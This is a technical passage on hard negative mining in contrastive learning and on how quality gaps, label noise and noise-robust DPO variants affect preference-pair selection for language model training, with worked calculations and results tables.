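In an embedding space, a match and a non-match that are both close to the anchor are also close to each other. If both have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the anchor, their similarity with each other is at least 0.62. But two responses with the same reward score can have nothing else in common, so an argument for hard negatives doesn't automatically support using rejected responses whose wording is similar to that of the chosen ones.

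### Semi-hard negatives and collapse

The best-known early warning about hard negatives comes from face recognition. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to place photos of the same person close together. With d² for the squared distance between two embeddings, their triplet loss is

loss = max( 0, d²(anchor, match) − d²(anchor, non-match) + 0.2 )

Suppose the match is at a squared distance of 0.5. A non-match at 0.9 gives a loss of zero, so the network learns nothing from it. Most random non-matches soon become this easy, so the developer has to look for harder ones. A non-match at 0.6 gives a loss of 0.1. Schroff and colleagues call such cases semi-hard because the non-match is further away than the match, but by less than the required margin. A non-match at 0.4 is closer than the match and gives a loss of 0.3.

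Choosing the hardest non-matches could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same embedding. If all embeddings are identical, both distances are zero and the loss is 0.2, which is lower than the 0.3 for the non-match at 0.4. A network trained only on non-matches closer than the match can therefore lower its loss by mapping every face to the same point.

Schroff and colleagues instead used semi-hard negatives, which they picked from batches of about 1,800 photos using the current network. Their system, FaceNet, reached 99.63% accuracy on a standard face-matching test, with 30% fewer errors than the previous best published result. They warned that mislabeled and badly photographed faces would dominate a search for the hardest examples across the whole dataset.

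*Mathematical Justification of Hard Negative Mining via Isometric Approximation Theorem* (2022) reviews both successes and collapses in training on the hardest non-matches, so it does not support a blanket ban on them. Some of the collapses occurred with batches of thousands, where the hardest non-match is likely to be extremely close. According to *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017), the update from a very close non-match also has a nearly random direction. That paper instead samples non-matches from a wide range of distances, which improved results with almost every loss tested.

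Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, describe a problem they call entanglement. When an anchor and a non-match have nearly the same embedding, a network update that moves the anchor towards its match tends to move the non-match with it. This resembles likelihood displacement, because in both cases the two items depend on the same parameters, so training can't move one without affecting the other.

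The remedy is to ignore the match whenever the non-match is closer to the anchor, and only push the non-match away. This let the network learn from the hardest examples and improved image search on datasets where items of the same class look very different.

### Controlling hardness and correcting for false negatives

FaceNet's training photos were labeled by person. Much contrastive learning has no such labels, so it makes a match by altering the anchor, for instance by cropping a photo, and treats other items as non-matches. Some of these items should match the anchor, and researchers call them false negatives.

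Searching for hard negatives makes false negatives much more common. Suppose 1% of passages answer a query but aren't labeled as answers, and their similarity to the query averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The other passages average 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.15. A random passage has a 1% chance of being a false negative, but if similarities in both groups are normally distributed, 69% of passages with a similarity above 0.7 are false negatives.

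In October 2020, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, proposed a way to control this trade-off. They sample a non-match x⁻ with probability

q(x⁻) ∝ exp(β · s(x, x⁻)) · p(x⁻)

Here p is the ordinary sampling distribution, s is the similarity to the anchor x after scaling by the temperature, and β, which is unrelated to DPO's β, sets the hardness. At β = 0, similarity has no influence on sampling. At β = 1, the three non-matches in the egg example would have sampling probabilities of 80%, 18% and 2%. Since InfoNCE also gives close non-matches more weight, the hard-boiled passage would then supply about 95% of the non-match total inside the loss.

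The correction for false negatives starts from the fact that q mixes true and false non-matches. If c is the share of items in the anchor's own class, then for the quantity exp(s) that enters the loss,

average over true non-matches = ( average over all samples − c · average over same-class samples ) / (1 − c)

The second average uses the same hardness weighting. Robinson and colleagues estimate this average from altered copies of the anchor because they don't know which other items share its class. They apply the method by reweighting a normal batch, which takes two extra lines of code.

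Simple classifiers trained on the method's embeddings were more accurate than those trained on embeddings from SimCLR, a standard contrastive method, by 7.3 points on the image set STL10 and 3 points on CIFAR100. On tinyImageNet, accuracy rose from 53.4% to 57.0%, while the correction alone gave 53.7%. On CIFAR10, a small gain disappeared when each anchor had more non-matches. The method also improved results on six of eight graph datasets and matched or beat the baseline on five of six sentence tasks. On STL10, it needed 60 passes through the data to match what SimCLR reached in 400.

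Raising β further did not always help. But when the researchers used true labels to find same-class examples for the correction, accuracy kept rising with β until it leveled off. This suggests that false negatives, not hardness itself, caused much of the harm. *Supervised Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used labels more directly, excluding items of the anchor's class and then favoring the closest of the rest. This worked better than using labels or hardness alone.

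### Near misses in search

Developers of search models often look for hard negatives by running the current model and taking high-ranking passages that nobody has marked as correct. To avoid false negatives, they can drop any passage that scores too close to the match, for example above 95% of its score. In the egg example, the limit would be 0.855, so the passage about hard-boiled eggs would stay.

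A score limit can also discard the most useful examples, because the score comes from the model that needs correcting. *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) gives an example from political debate. The anchor argues that something should be legal. A near-copy changes "legal" to "illegal" and reverses the argument, while a true match expresses the original view in different words. The untrained embedding model gives the near-copy a similarity of 0.87 and the match only 0.82. A limit at 95% of the match's score would remove the near-copy, even though it is a real non-match that the model wrongly scores above the match.

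Blair and colleagues wanted embeddings that reflect whether people would agree with a statement, regardless of its wording. They tested whether the improvement comes from hard non-matches, which keep the anchor's wording but reverse its view, or from hard matches, which keep the view but change the wording. GPT-4o rewrote the same 2,000 statements in four ways to produce these and two easier types. Easy matches kept almost the same wording, while easy non-matches changed both the view and the wording. The average Jaccard overlap with the anchor was 0.70 for hard non-matches, 0.12 for easy non-matches, 0.12 for hard matches and 0.91 for easy matches. The researchers trained a model on 750 triplets of each kind, using the Bradley–Terry loss.

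| Training triplets | Accuracy on hard cases | Accuracy on real votes and ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| Easy match, easy non-match | 71.1% | 64.3% |
| Hard match, easy non-match | 74.1% | 66.0% |
| Easy match, hard non-match | 78.9% | 66.8% |
| Hard match, hard non-match | 79.9% | 68.5% |

The hard cases came from the same rewriting prompt as the hard training triplets, so the last column is the fairer test. It covers 11 datasets in which people judged statements written by others or by a model. The four training sets rank in the same order in both columns, but hard matches matter more on the real data. Adding them to hard non-matches raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the real data and 1.0 on the hard cases. Easy triplets raised accuracy on the hard cases by almost 23 points but slightly lowered it on the real data.

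In preference training, the nearest equivalent of a hard match is a good response that doesn't look like the other chosen ones. A dataset whose rejected responses are near misses but whose chosen responses all share one style could miss this part of the benefit. Blair and colleagues also stopped training early because the shared wording always pointed to the wrong answer. With longer training, the model would have learned to avoid shared wording instead of ignoring it.

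*RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines hard negatives with minimal edits. The method collects high-ranking mistakes made by CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A language model checks that the dataset's own match is correct and that the supposed mistake isn't another valid match. An editor then fixes only the detail that made the result wrong. For example, when a search for someone playing chess alone returns a photo of several players, the editor produces a similar photo with a single player. The edited image becomes an additional match, and the original remains a non-match.

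On 29,000 training images from the COCO dataset, this raised the share of images for which CLIP ranked a correct caption first from 60.54% to 62.64%. For finding an image from a caption, the figure rose from 44.15% to 46.11%. The method used 107,000 synthetic examples, fewer than any of the rival methods in the comparison. Removing parts of it gave these results:

| Version | Image to caption | Caption to image |
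|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.64 | 46.11 |
| No check for false negatives or faulty matches | 61.98 | 44.87 |
| Edited versions not used as additional matches | 61.64 | 44.92 |
| Mistakes used as non-matches, without edits | 60.83 | 44.20 |
| Edits of examples not chosen from the model's mistakes | 60.54 | 43.69 |
| Ordinary training | 60.54 | 44.15 |

Using the model's mistakes alone was hardly better than ordinary training, and using edits that ignored its mistakes didn't help either. The gain required combining the mistakes with edits. CLAIR similarly pairs answers with revisions, but it revises every answer, whether or not the model made a serious mistake. A developer could instead revise only the answers that fail a test.

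The value of near misses also depends on how a developer measures progress. In *Alignment under Hard Negative Re-Pairing*, Weng, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave every image the caption of a similar image and recalculated several measures for 22 models. Two annotators both judged an estimated 61% of the new captions wrong. Measures of whether images and captions have the same broad structure changed fairly little, but the rate at which models ranked the assigned caption first fell to about a tenth of its original value. A test that measures only broad relevance could likewise fail to detect what a language model learns from near misses.

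### What carries over to preference pairs

The case for training on the model's own mistakes carries over fairly well. DPO starts with equal weight on all pairs, then gives more weight to those the model orders wrongly, much as InfoNCE gives more weight to close non-matches. But InfoNCE can compare a match with hundreds of non-matches at once and shift its emphasis among them as the model improves. An ordinary preference pair has only one rejected response, so its difficulty depends on which response the developer chose. A response that was difficult when the developer built the dataset may be easy by the time the model trains on it, whereas FaceNet selected new non-matches for every batch.

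Easy examples may still help. The review *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024) describes easy non-matches as a useful supplement to hard ones, in part because they can be used to make harder ones.

False negatives also have a counterpart in preference data: a rejected response that is as good as the chosen one or better. In both fields, looking for closer pairs turns up more of these errors. Blair and colleagues tested their effect by swapping the match and non-match in some of their hard triplets. Swapping 10% lowered accuracy on hard cases from 80.0% to 77.1%. Swapping 30% lowered it to 64.1%, but lowered accuracy on real judgments by less than a point. Wrong labels on close pairs may therefore harm a model's ability to make fine distinctions long before a general benchmark shows a problem.

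The correction that Robinson and colleagues use is harder to apply to preference data. It requires a rough estimate of how often a random item belongs to the anchor's class, and it uses altered copies of the anchor to stand in for such items. A developer would need to know how often the rejected response is better than the chosen one, and that rate varies with the prompt, the judge and the quality gap. Asking a second judge about the closest pairs is more direct, though judges make most of their mistakes on those pairs.

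The biggest difference is that an embedding model only has to separate items. In the egg example, the search would work better if the match's similarity fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while the hard-boiled passage's fell from 0.8 to 0.3, as long as other passages stayed below 0.6. The search can return only passages that exist, and developers can compare all of them.

A language model can produce any text, so it must keep the chosen response probable as well as rank it above the rejected one. Likelihood displacement can therefore do harm even when the model ranks the pair correctly. Xuan and colleagues' remedy, which only pushes the non-match away, would be especially risky here because nothing would keep the chosen response's probability from falling.

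Reward models are closer to embedding models and avoid this danger. Crome already uses a form of hard-negative mining to select edited pairs for its reward model.

### Hard Preference Sampling

*HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea directly to language models. Its method, Hard Preference Sampling, counts a rejected response as hard when its reward is close to the chosen response's. Zou, Lin and colleagues decided against measuring hardness by embedding similarity because they considered good embeddings of generated responses impractical to obtain. Their hard pairs therefore have small quality gaps, but not necessarily similar wording.

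Zou and colleagues used two datasets of helpful and safe dialogue, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF. For each prompt, a Llama-3 model generated 100 more responses, and a reward model scored them. The researchers used the best response as the chosen one and drew a rejected response with probability proportional to exp(γ · reward). If three candidates for the rejected response have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, a γ of 5 selects the best of them 92% of the time, and a γ of −5 selects the worst equally often. They raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the rejected responses were mostly obvious failures at first and near misses later.

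A version of Llama-3-8B was trained with several losses. The table compares ordinary DPO, which pairs the best response with the worst, with DPO using Hard Preference Sampling. The margin is the chosen response's log-probability minus the rejected response's, each measured relative to the reference model.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | DPO with Hard Preference Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Margin, HH-RLHF | 0.35 | 2.72 |
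| Margin, PKU-SafeRLHF | −5.44 | −5.36 |
| Score from a separate reward model, HH-RLHF | 0.431 | 0.430 |
| Score from a separate reward model, PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.417 | 0.407 |
| Human rating from 1 to 5, both datasets | 3.82 | 3.93 |

The margin grew a lot on HH-RLHF but hardly changed on PKU-SafeRLHF, where it remained negative. With the four other losses, the gain on HH-RLHF over the same kind of best-and-worst pairing was below 0.9. Scores from the separate reward model did not improve. But Qwen2.5-72B, used as a judge on HH-RLHF, chose the new method's answers in 58.7% of comparisons and ordinary DPO's in 13.6%, with ties in the rest. Human raters found a smaller difference, but they compared answers to only 30 prompts.

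Zou and colleagues treat a larger margin as a sign that the model will produce fewer harmful responses. Their argument assumes that the chosen response's reward stays fixed, but likelihood displacement can lower it. The loss may also widen the margin for a reason unrelated to how hard the negatives are. It multiplies the rejected response's term by N, the number of rejected responses available. If that factor remains when training draws just one of them, the loss is −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l − log N), where r_w and r_l are the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses. With N at 100, the chosen response's reward must exceed the rejected one's by 4.6 more than in DPO to reach the same loss.

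Xiao and colleagues found that the worst response in a large pool is a poor choice for the rejected one, so part of the improvement in the judge's and raters' preferences may also come from using it less often than the baseline does. Comparing the method with training on rejected responses drawn at random from the same pool, using the same loss, would show how much the hard ones add.

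## Small quality gaps and wrong labels

Hard Preference Sampling looks for rejected responses whose rewards are close to the chosen response's. People and judges mislabel such pairs more often than any others, so a developer who wants them also has to deal with label noise.

### How the error rate depends on the gap

Under the Bradley–Terry model, a labeler marks the worse response as chosen with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between the two responses' scores. The results are similar if the labeler instead perceives each response's quality with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The labeler then picks the worse response with probability Φ(−gap/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

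| Quality gap | Wrong labels, Bradley–Terry | Wrong labels, normal errors | Wrong majorities of five independent Bradley–Terry votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 36% | 28% |
| 2 | 12% | 8% | 1.4% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |

How often labels are wrong depends on the quality gap that the judge can perceive. A pharmacist will rarely prefer the answer with 9 grams of paracetamol, but a judge who doesn't know the correct dose sees two equally good answers and has to guess.

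A consistent bias in the judge also adds the most errors on close pairs. If the worse response is longer and the judge adds 1 point for length, the Bradley–Terry error rates rise to 62%, 27% and 5%, from the smallest quality gap to the largest. Asking the same judge again will not remove these errors.

A wrong label on a close pair probably does less harm, because the response it favors is nearly as good. Multiplying the gap by the Bradley–Terry error rate gives a rough estimate of the harm per pair, which is 0.19 at a gap of 0.5, 0.24 at a gap of 2 and 0.07 at a gap of 4. Of these three, the estimate is highest at a gap of 2, even though pairs with a gap of 0.5 have the most errors.

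### Why a close contest can still be informative

The statistics of experimental design gives a reason to prefer close pairs. Suppose a response's score is a weighted sum of features, such as accuracy and brevity, and training has to estimate the weights. If two responses differ by x in one feature, and one of them has probability p of winning, the label carries this much information about the feature's weight:

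information = p(1 − p) · x²

The variance of the best estimate is roughly one divided by the total information from all pairs. The first factor, p(1 − p), is largest when p is one half, and it falls from 0.235 at a gap of 0.5 to 0.018 at a gap of 4. For the same difference in features, the closer pair is 13 times as informative, even though its label is wrong 38% of the time. When the gap is large, the label is almost certain in advance, so observing it adds little information. But identical responses provide no information, because x² is zero.

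If quality depends on a single feature with a weight of 1, the gap equals x, so one factor rises as the gap grows while the other falls. The information is 0.06 at a gap of 0.5, 0.42 at 2 and 0.28 at 4. It peaks at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time.

When quality depends on several features, large differences can cancel out. One answer may be much more accurate and the other much clearer, so their scores are equal. A label on this pair is very informative about how much accuracy matters compared with clarity. By this formula, the ideal pair is close in quality but very different in content. Near-copies differ in almost no features, so their label is informative only about whatever the edit changed. This is useful to a developer who wants to teach that specific change.

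In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) prove a bound on the error of a DPO-trained model's parameters that depends on the same two factors. The bound gets tighter as the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), increases and as the differences between the responses' features spread over more directions.

### How agreement falls as the gap narrows

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs from HH-RLHF 12 times each. They sorted the pairs into fifths by the gap between the two responses' reward model scores. In the fifth with the widest gaps, GPT-4 gave the same verdict all 12 times on more than half of the pairs and agreed with the dataset's human labels 83% of the time. In the fifth with the narrowest gaps, it gave the same verdict every time on fewer than 40% of pairs and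 agreed with the human labels less than half the time.

GPT-4 was nevertheless quite consistent on the closest pairs, favoring the same response at least 10 times out of 12 on about 60% of them. Twelve independent Bradley–Terry labels at a gap of 0.5 would agree this often only 11% of the time. GPT-4's consistency may just reflect the same bias in each judgment.

People also disagree more about good responses than about bad ones. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* (2024), two annotators scored each response from 1 to 5 using a rubric and a model answer. Their scores differed by two points or more about 17% of the time, and they agreed most often on responses with the lowest score. Labels may therefore be less reliable for pairs of good and excellent responses than for pairs of poor and good ones, even if the ratings are equally far apart.

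Language model judges tend to fail on the items that people disagree about. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labeled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the data. A language model's labels matched theirs more often when the people agreed with each other. When all five agreed, the model matched 93% of yes-or-no labels but only 63% of ratings on a finer scale. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in text classification, where different language models also disagreed with each other most on the texts that people disagreed about.

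### How noise shrinks the learned gap

If labels followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the wrong ones would not mislead a reward model on average. For example, the reward model would learn that the gap between two responses is 0.5 because the worse one wins 38% of the time. Deng and colleagues consider additional noise, where the labeler perceives the true gap plus a random error.

Suppose the true gap is 2 and the labeler's error is +2 or −2 with equal probability. The labeler then perceives a gap of 4 or 0 and picks the better response 98% or 50% of the time, which averages 74%. A model trained on these labels learns the gap that corresponds to 74%, which is 1.05 instead of 2. Deng and colleagues call this reduction parameter shrinkage. With overwhelming noise, every label would be a coin toss and the model would learn no gap.

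Keeping only the pairs with the widest measured gaps inflates the learned gaps instead of shrinking them. Pairs are more likely to be selected when error has widened their measured gaps, so their labels look more decisive than they should. Deng and colleagues suggest that this inflation can offset the shrinkage. They also warn that if the selected labels never contradict each other, the learned gaps can grow without limit, so training needs regularization or early stopping.

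Shrinkage alone is a weak reason to discard data. If noise shrank every gap by the same factor, the model would still rank the responses correctly, and a developer could compensate by lowering β. A simpler and stronger reason is that pairs with small gaps have more reversed labels.

Lin and colleagues found something like inflated confidence in reward models trained on the pairs with the widest gaps. These models were more confident about test pairs than models trained on random subsets, but about equally accurate. They still worked better for guiding reinforcement learning. When the reward model was trained on the 60% of pairs with the widest gaps, Llama-2-7B's answers beat the dataset's chosen responses in 89.8% of GPT-4's comparisons, compared with 80.1% when it was trained on all the pairs. The 60% cut-off gave the best result of several, so the comparison probably overstates the gain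 somewhat.

### Selecting a tenth of UltraFeedback

Because a single reward model can be wrong about a gap, Deng and colleagues combine an external reward model's gap with the implicit gap of a small model that they first train on 2,000 random pairs. Here a gap is negative when the reward favors the rejected response. They clip each gap m to a range from L to U and turn it into a rough probability that the label is right:

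P = (m − L) / (U − L)

They then combine the two probabilities with a rule that assumes the two sources make independent errors:

P_combined = P₁P₂ / ( P₁P₂ + (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) )

Two values of 0.9 combine to give 0.99, while 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.69, so a low value from either source lowers a pair's rank. If the gaps are added instead, a very large one can make up for a small one. In the original February 2025 version of Deng and colleagues' paper, adding worked much worse on summaries (63.75% against 83.25%) but slightly better in some other tests.

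They first trained a version of Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 pairs selected in different ways from three datasets: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. The table gives the trained models' win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pairs used for DPO | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.00 | 70.25 | 61.49 |
| Random | 46.50 | 84.25 | 82.86 |
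| Largest external gaps | 66.25 | 82.25 | 91.18 |
| External gaps near zero | 42.00 | 76.50 | 73.29 |
| Most negative external gaps | 22.00 | 69.75 | 25.84 |
| Largest combined values | 83.25 | 90.25 | 91.68 |
| Whole dataset | 36.75 | 92.00 | 80.99 |

Training on pairs with gaps near zero improved the model less than training on random pairs, but it still helped on all three datasets. The serious damage came from pairs with a wide gap in the wrong direction, which supports the idea that a wrong label does more harm when the responses are far apart in quality. The training loss fell about as fast on these pairs as on the best ones, so the problem was not visible in the loss.

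On HH-RLHF, training on the pairs with the largest gaps under the external reward model gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs. Training on the pairs with the largest implicit gaps gave the best result, 92.25, just ahead of training on the whole dataset. On TL;DR, however, the pairs with the largest implicit gaps gave only 30.75, below the untrained model. Neither gap measure was reliable on both datasets, which is the best argument for combining them.

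For their main test, Deng and colleagues selected 6,000 pairs, about 10% of UltraFeedback, and trained two versions of Llama-3-8B on them. They repeated this on the dataset whose responses came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They measured performance by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

| Pairs used for DPO | SFT model, UltraFeedback | Instruct model, UltraFeedback | SFT model, Llama responses | Instruct model, Llama responses |
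|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.61 | 22.92 | 9.61 | 22.92 |
| Random tenth | 12.33 | 22.74 | 11.58 | 31.51 |
| Largest external gaps | 16.61 | 26.28 | 21.11 | 35.10 |
| Largest implicit gaps | 19.33 | 29.71 | 18.88 | 33.71 |
| Largest combined values | 19.53 | 30.03 | 21.67 | 36.36 |
| Whole dataset | 17.32 | 28.64 | 19.92 | 32.31 |

With two exceptions, models trained on the selected tenth of the pairs scored 1.4 to 4.1 points higher than models trained on the whole dataset. The difference was larger for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 26.0 with the selected pairs and 18.0 with the whole dataset. Training on the whole dataset more than doubled the length of that model's answers, partly by teaching it to insert web links, and training on the selected pairs avoided this. Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gained only 0.2 points from the selection.

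Not all of this benefit comes from removing wrong labels. In the last column, a random tenth of the dataset did almost as well as the whole, so most of those pairs were redundant. AlpacaEval 2's judge may also favor the same kinds of responses as the reward model.

### Pairs that differ by one, two or three constraints

In *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) test gap size more cleanly, using prompts with several constraints, such as a word limit and a required tone. Developers usually choose the response that satisfies more constraints, but it may still fail one that the rejected response satisfies, and the label then rewards that failure. When the researchers paired sampled responses directly, only 63% of pairs were free of this problem.

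They fix this by changing the prompt. If the chosen response breaks the constraint "fewer than 200 words", they rewrite the constraint as "at least 200 words". After they reverse every constraint it breaks, the chosen response satisfies them all, and the gap is the number of constraints on which the two responses differ. They built three sets of 5,000 pairs and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each. They evaluated the models on SysBench and Multi-IF, which both test instruction following over several turns of conversation.

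| Gap in constraints | SysBench, constraints met | SysBench, instructions fully met | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9 | 55.9 | 74.7 | 58.0 |
| 1 | 80.9 | 67.7 | 75.1 | 59.4 |
| 2 | 82.9 | 70.3 | 75.5 | 59.8 |
| 3 or more | 83.2 | 69.9 | 76.5 | 61.3 |

A gap of 1 performed worst on every measure, but it still brought most of the improvement on SysBench. Gaps of 2 and gaps of 3 or more were nearly tied on SysBench, while the widest gaps had a small advantage on Multi-IF.

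Huang and colleagues attribute the pattern to mistakes by the model that checks the constraints. If each recorded difference has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, a pair with a gap of 1 has no correct differences 10% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a pair with a gap of 3. However, 5,000 pairs with a gap of 3 also contain 15,000 differences to learn from, while 5,000 pairs with a gap of 1 contain only 5,000. This could produce the same pattern even if the checking model made no mistakes.

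### Judging again, and discarding ties

Repeated judging helps least when the two responses are close in quality, which is where labels are most often wrong. Five independent votes cut the error rate from 12% to 1.4% at a gap of 2, but only from 38% to 28% at a gap of 0.5. Getting below 5% at the smaller gap would take more than 40 votes. Lin and colleagues calculate that estimating p itself to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes up to 97 labels for a close pair. Repeated verdicts from one model are also not independent, so it is better to use different judges and to swap the order of the responses.

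*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that the variation in one judge's scores correlates weakly with disagreement among people, so it can still give some warning of that disagreement.

It is often cheaper to let labelers declare a tie and then drop the pair. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), people compared 96 pairs of conversations and called 39 of them equally good. On the other 57, their preference matched an automatic correctness score 72% of the time. If they had picked a winner at random for every tie, the overall match would have been about 63%. Developers can also keep the ties and use them, as Crome does, to teach a reward model which differences to ignore.

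### Label smoothing and noise-corrected DPO

Another option is to keep the noisy pairs and change the loss. Let ε be the share of labels flipped at random, and let u again be the chosen response's lead in implicit reward. The ordinary DPO loss is L = −log sigmoid(u), and the loss with the label reversed is L′ = −log sigmoid(−u).

Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for DPO in 2023, mixes the two:

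smoothed loss = (1 − ε) L + ε L′

Chowdhury and colleagues instead subtract the reversed loss:

corrected loss = [ (1 − ε) L − ε L′ ] / (1 − 2ε)

The subtraction makes the corrected loss equal to the clean DPO loss on average. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the model gives the truly better response a lead of 2, so the clean loss is 0.127. The corrected loss is −0.540 if the label is right and 2.794 if it is flipped. The average is 0.8 × (−0.540) + 0.2 × 2.794 = 0.127, the same as the clean loss.

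The two methods change the size of the update in opposite ways. The weight on the usual DPO direction is sigmoid(−u) for DPO, sigmoid(−u) − ε for label smoothing and sigmoid(−u) + ε/(1 − 2ε) for the corrected loss. With ε at 0.2, this gives:

| Lead of the labeled winner | DPO | Label smoothing | Noise-corrected DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.68 | 1.21 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.45 |

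Label smoothing widens the lead only up to 1.39, where the model gives the label a probability of 80%, and reduces any larger lead. The corrected loss keeps widening the lead however large it becomes, because its weight stays above 0.33. On a flipped pair, it trains the model strongly toward the worse response, and correct pairs have to outweigh this. A large model that can memorize individual pairs may not average them, so early stopping seems wise.

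Correcting the loss function for flipped labels doesn't restore the information they remove. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, Chowdhury and colleagues' theory implies that reaching the same accuracy as with clean labels takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many with 10% of labels flipped, 2.8 times with 20%, and 25 times with 40%.

In their experiment, GPT-2-large learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 pairs. They removed pairs with very small gaps and then flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the corrected loss, which was as good as DPO trained on clean labels.

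### How much noise DPO tolerates

More recent measurements are less favorable to the corrected loss. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. A reward model compared the resulting responses with those from DPO trained on the unflipped labels. A score of 50 means the two were equally good.

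| Method | No flips | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 |
| Label smoothing | | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 |
| Noise-corrected DPO | | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 |

Ordinary DPO loses about 4 points with 10% of labels flipped and over 15 with 30%. The corrected loss recovers part of this, while label smoothing does worse than ordinary DPO, although both methods use the true flip rate. Step size may explain part of the difference. At the start of training, all three losses move the model in the same direction, but label smoothing takes smaller steps than ordinary DPO and the corrected loss takes larger ones.

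The last two methods treat pairs individually. *PLC-DPO* (2026) divides each pair's weight among three possibilities: a correct label, a flipped label and a tie. Luo and colleagues' RW-DPO treats a label as correct unless the partly trained model clearly contradicts it. Both did better than DPO on clean labels at every flip rate, but apparently not by finding the flips. RW-DPO flagged only about 30% of the flipped pairs, and at least half of its flags were false alarms. PLC-DPO's corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance. Both also beat DPO when no labels had been flipped, so they may help mainly by reducing the influence of pairs that seem doubtful given the model's predictions. The wrong labels already in UltraFeedback could also explain some of this gain.

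Luo and colleagues prove that no method can reliably find flipped labels when gaps are small and each pair has only one label. Even a detector that knew the true gap would be wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^gap), or 38% of the time at a gap of 0.5. Finding every flipped label in a dataset of 20,000 pairs would require gaps of about 10.

Other studies also find that flipped labels harm ordinary DPO. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) finds that DPO is robust to noise in individual responses but not to flipped labels. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), every method tested, including the paper's own, got worse as the share of flipped labels grew.

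These experiments flip labels at random, so they reverse wide-gap pairs as often as close ones. Natural errors fall mostly on close pairs, where they probably cost less. A dataset on which people disagree 25% of the time is therefore likely to do less harm than one with 25% of its labels flipped at random. (The next section covers a test that flips labels on difficult pairs.)

### Estimating the error rate of a dataset

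A developer can measure the problem by relabeling a sample, much as Lin and colleagues did. One way is to draw 500 random pairs, score them with a reward model that was not used in the original labeling, and sort them by the absolute difference between the two responses' scores. People or a different judge then relabel the pairs without seeing the old labels, with the two responses in random order.

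If the new labels are much more reliable than the old ones, the rate of disagreement is the error rate. If both sets have the same error rate e and their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − e)² + e², so e = ½ [ 1 − √(2 · agreement − 1) ]

Here is an invented result for five groups of 100 pairs.

| Group by gap | Agreement | Estimated error rate |
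|---|---|---|
| Narrowest | 55% | 34% |
| Second | 66% | 22% |
| Third | 76% | 14% |
| Fourth | 85% | 8% |
| Widest | 92% | 4% |

The average error rate is about 16%, and dropping the narrowest group would lower it to 12%. With 100 pairs per group, an agreement of 76% could easily be off by 8 points in either direction, so small differences between groups mean little. If agreement in a group is 50% or less, the formula no longer applies, and the developer can treat those labels as random. Two judges that share a bias will agree on wrong labels, which makes the estimated error rate too low.

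These error rates should not be used directly as ε in the corrected loss, because they include the upsets that Bradley–Terry already expects at small gaps, while ε covers only additional flips. The group with the widest gaps gives a better estimate of ε, because Bradley–Terry predicts very few upsets there. If that group also has a high error rate, small gaps are not the main problem, and the developer should look for another cause, such as a judge that rewards length or a script that swapped the two responses.

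## Filtering, ordering and reweighting pairs by difficulty

Researchers have variously recommended dropping difficult pairs, leaving them until last, giving them a different loss, or training almost entirely on them. They disagree partly about what "difficult" means. Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if a judge rated its two responses almost equally. Others call a pair difficult if a model trained on similar data still ranks the two responses wrongly or with little confidence, regardless of the judge's rating.

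### How late a model learns a pair

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, recommend dropping difficult pairs. They measure difficulty by a pair's learned step, the point in DPO training after which the chosen response's implicit reward stays more than 0.4 above the rejected response's. They compute it only for pairs outside the training data, so that a pair can't look easy just because the model saw it early.

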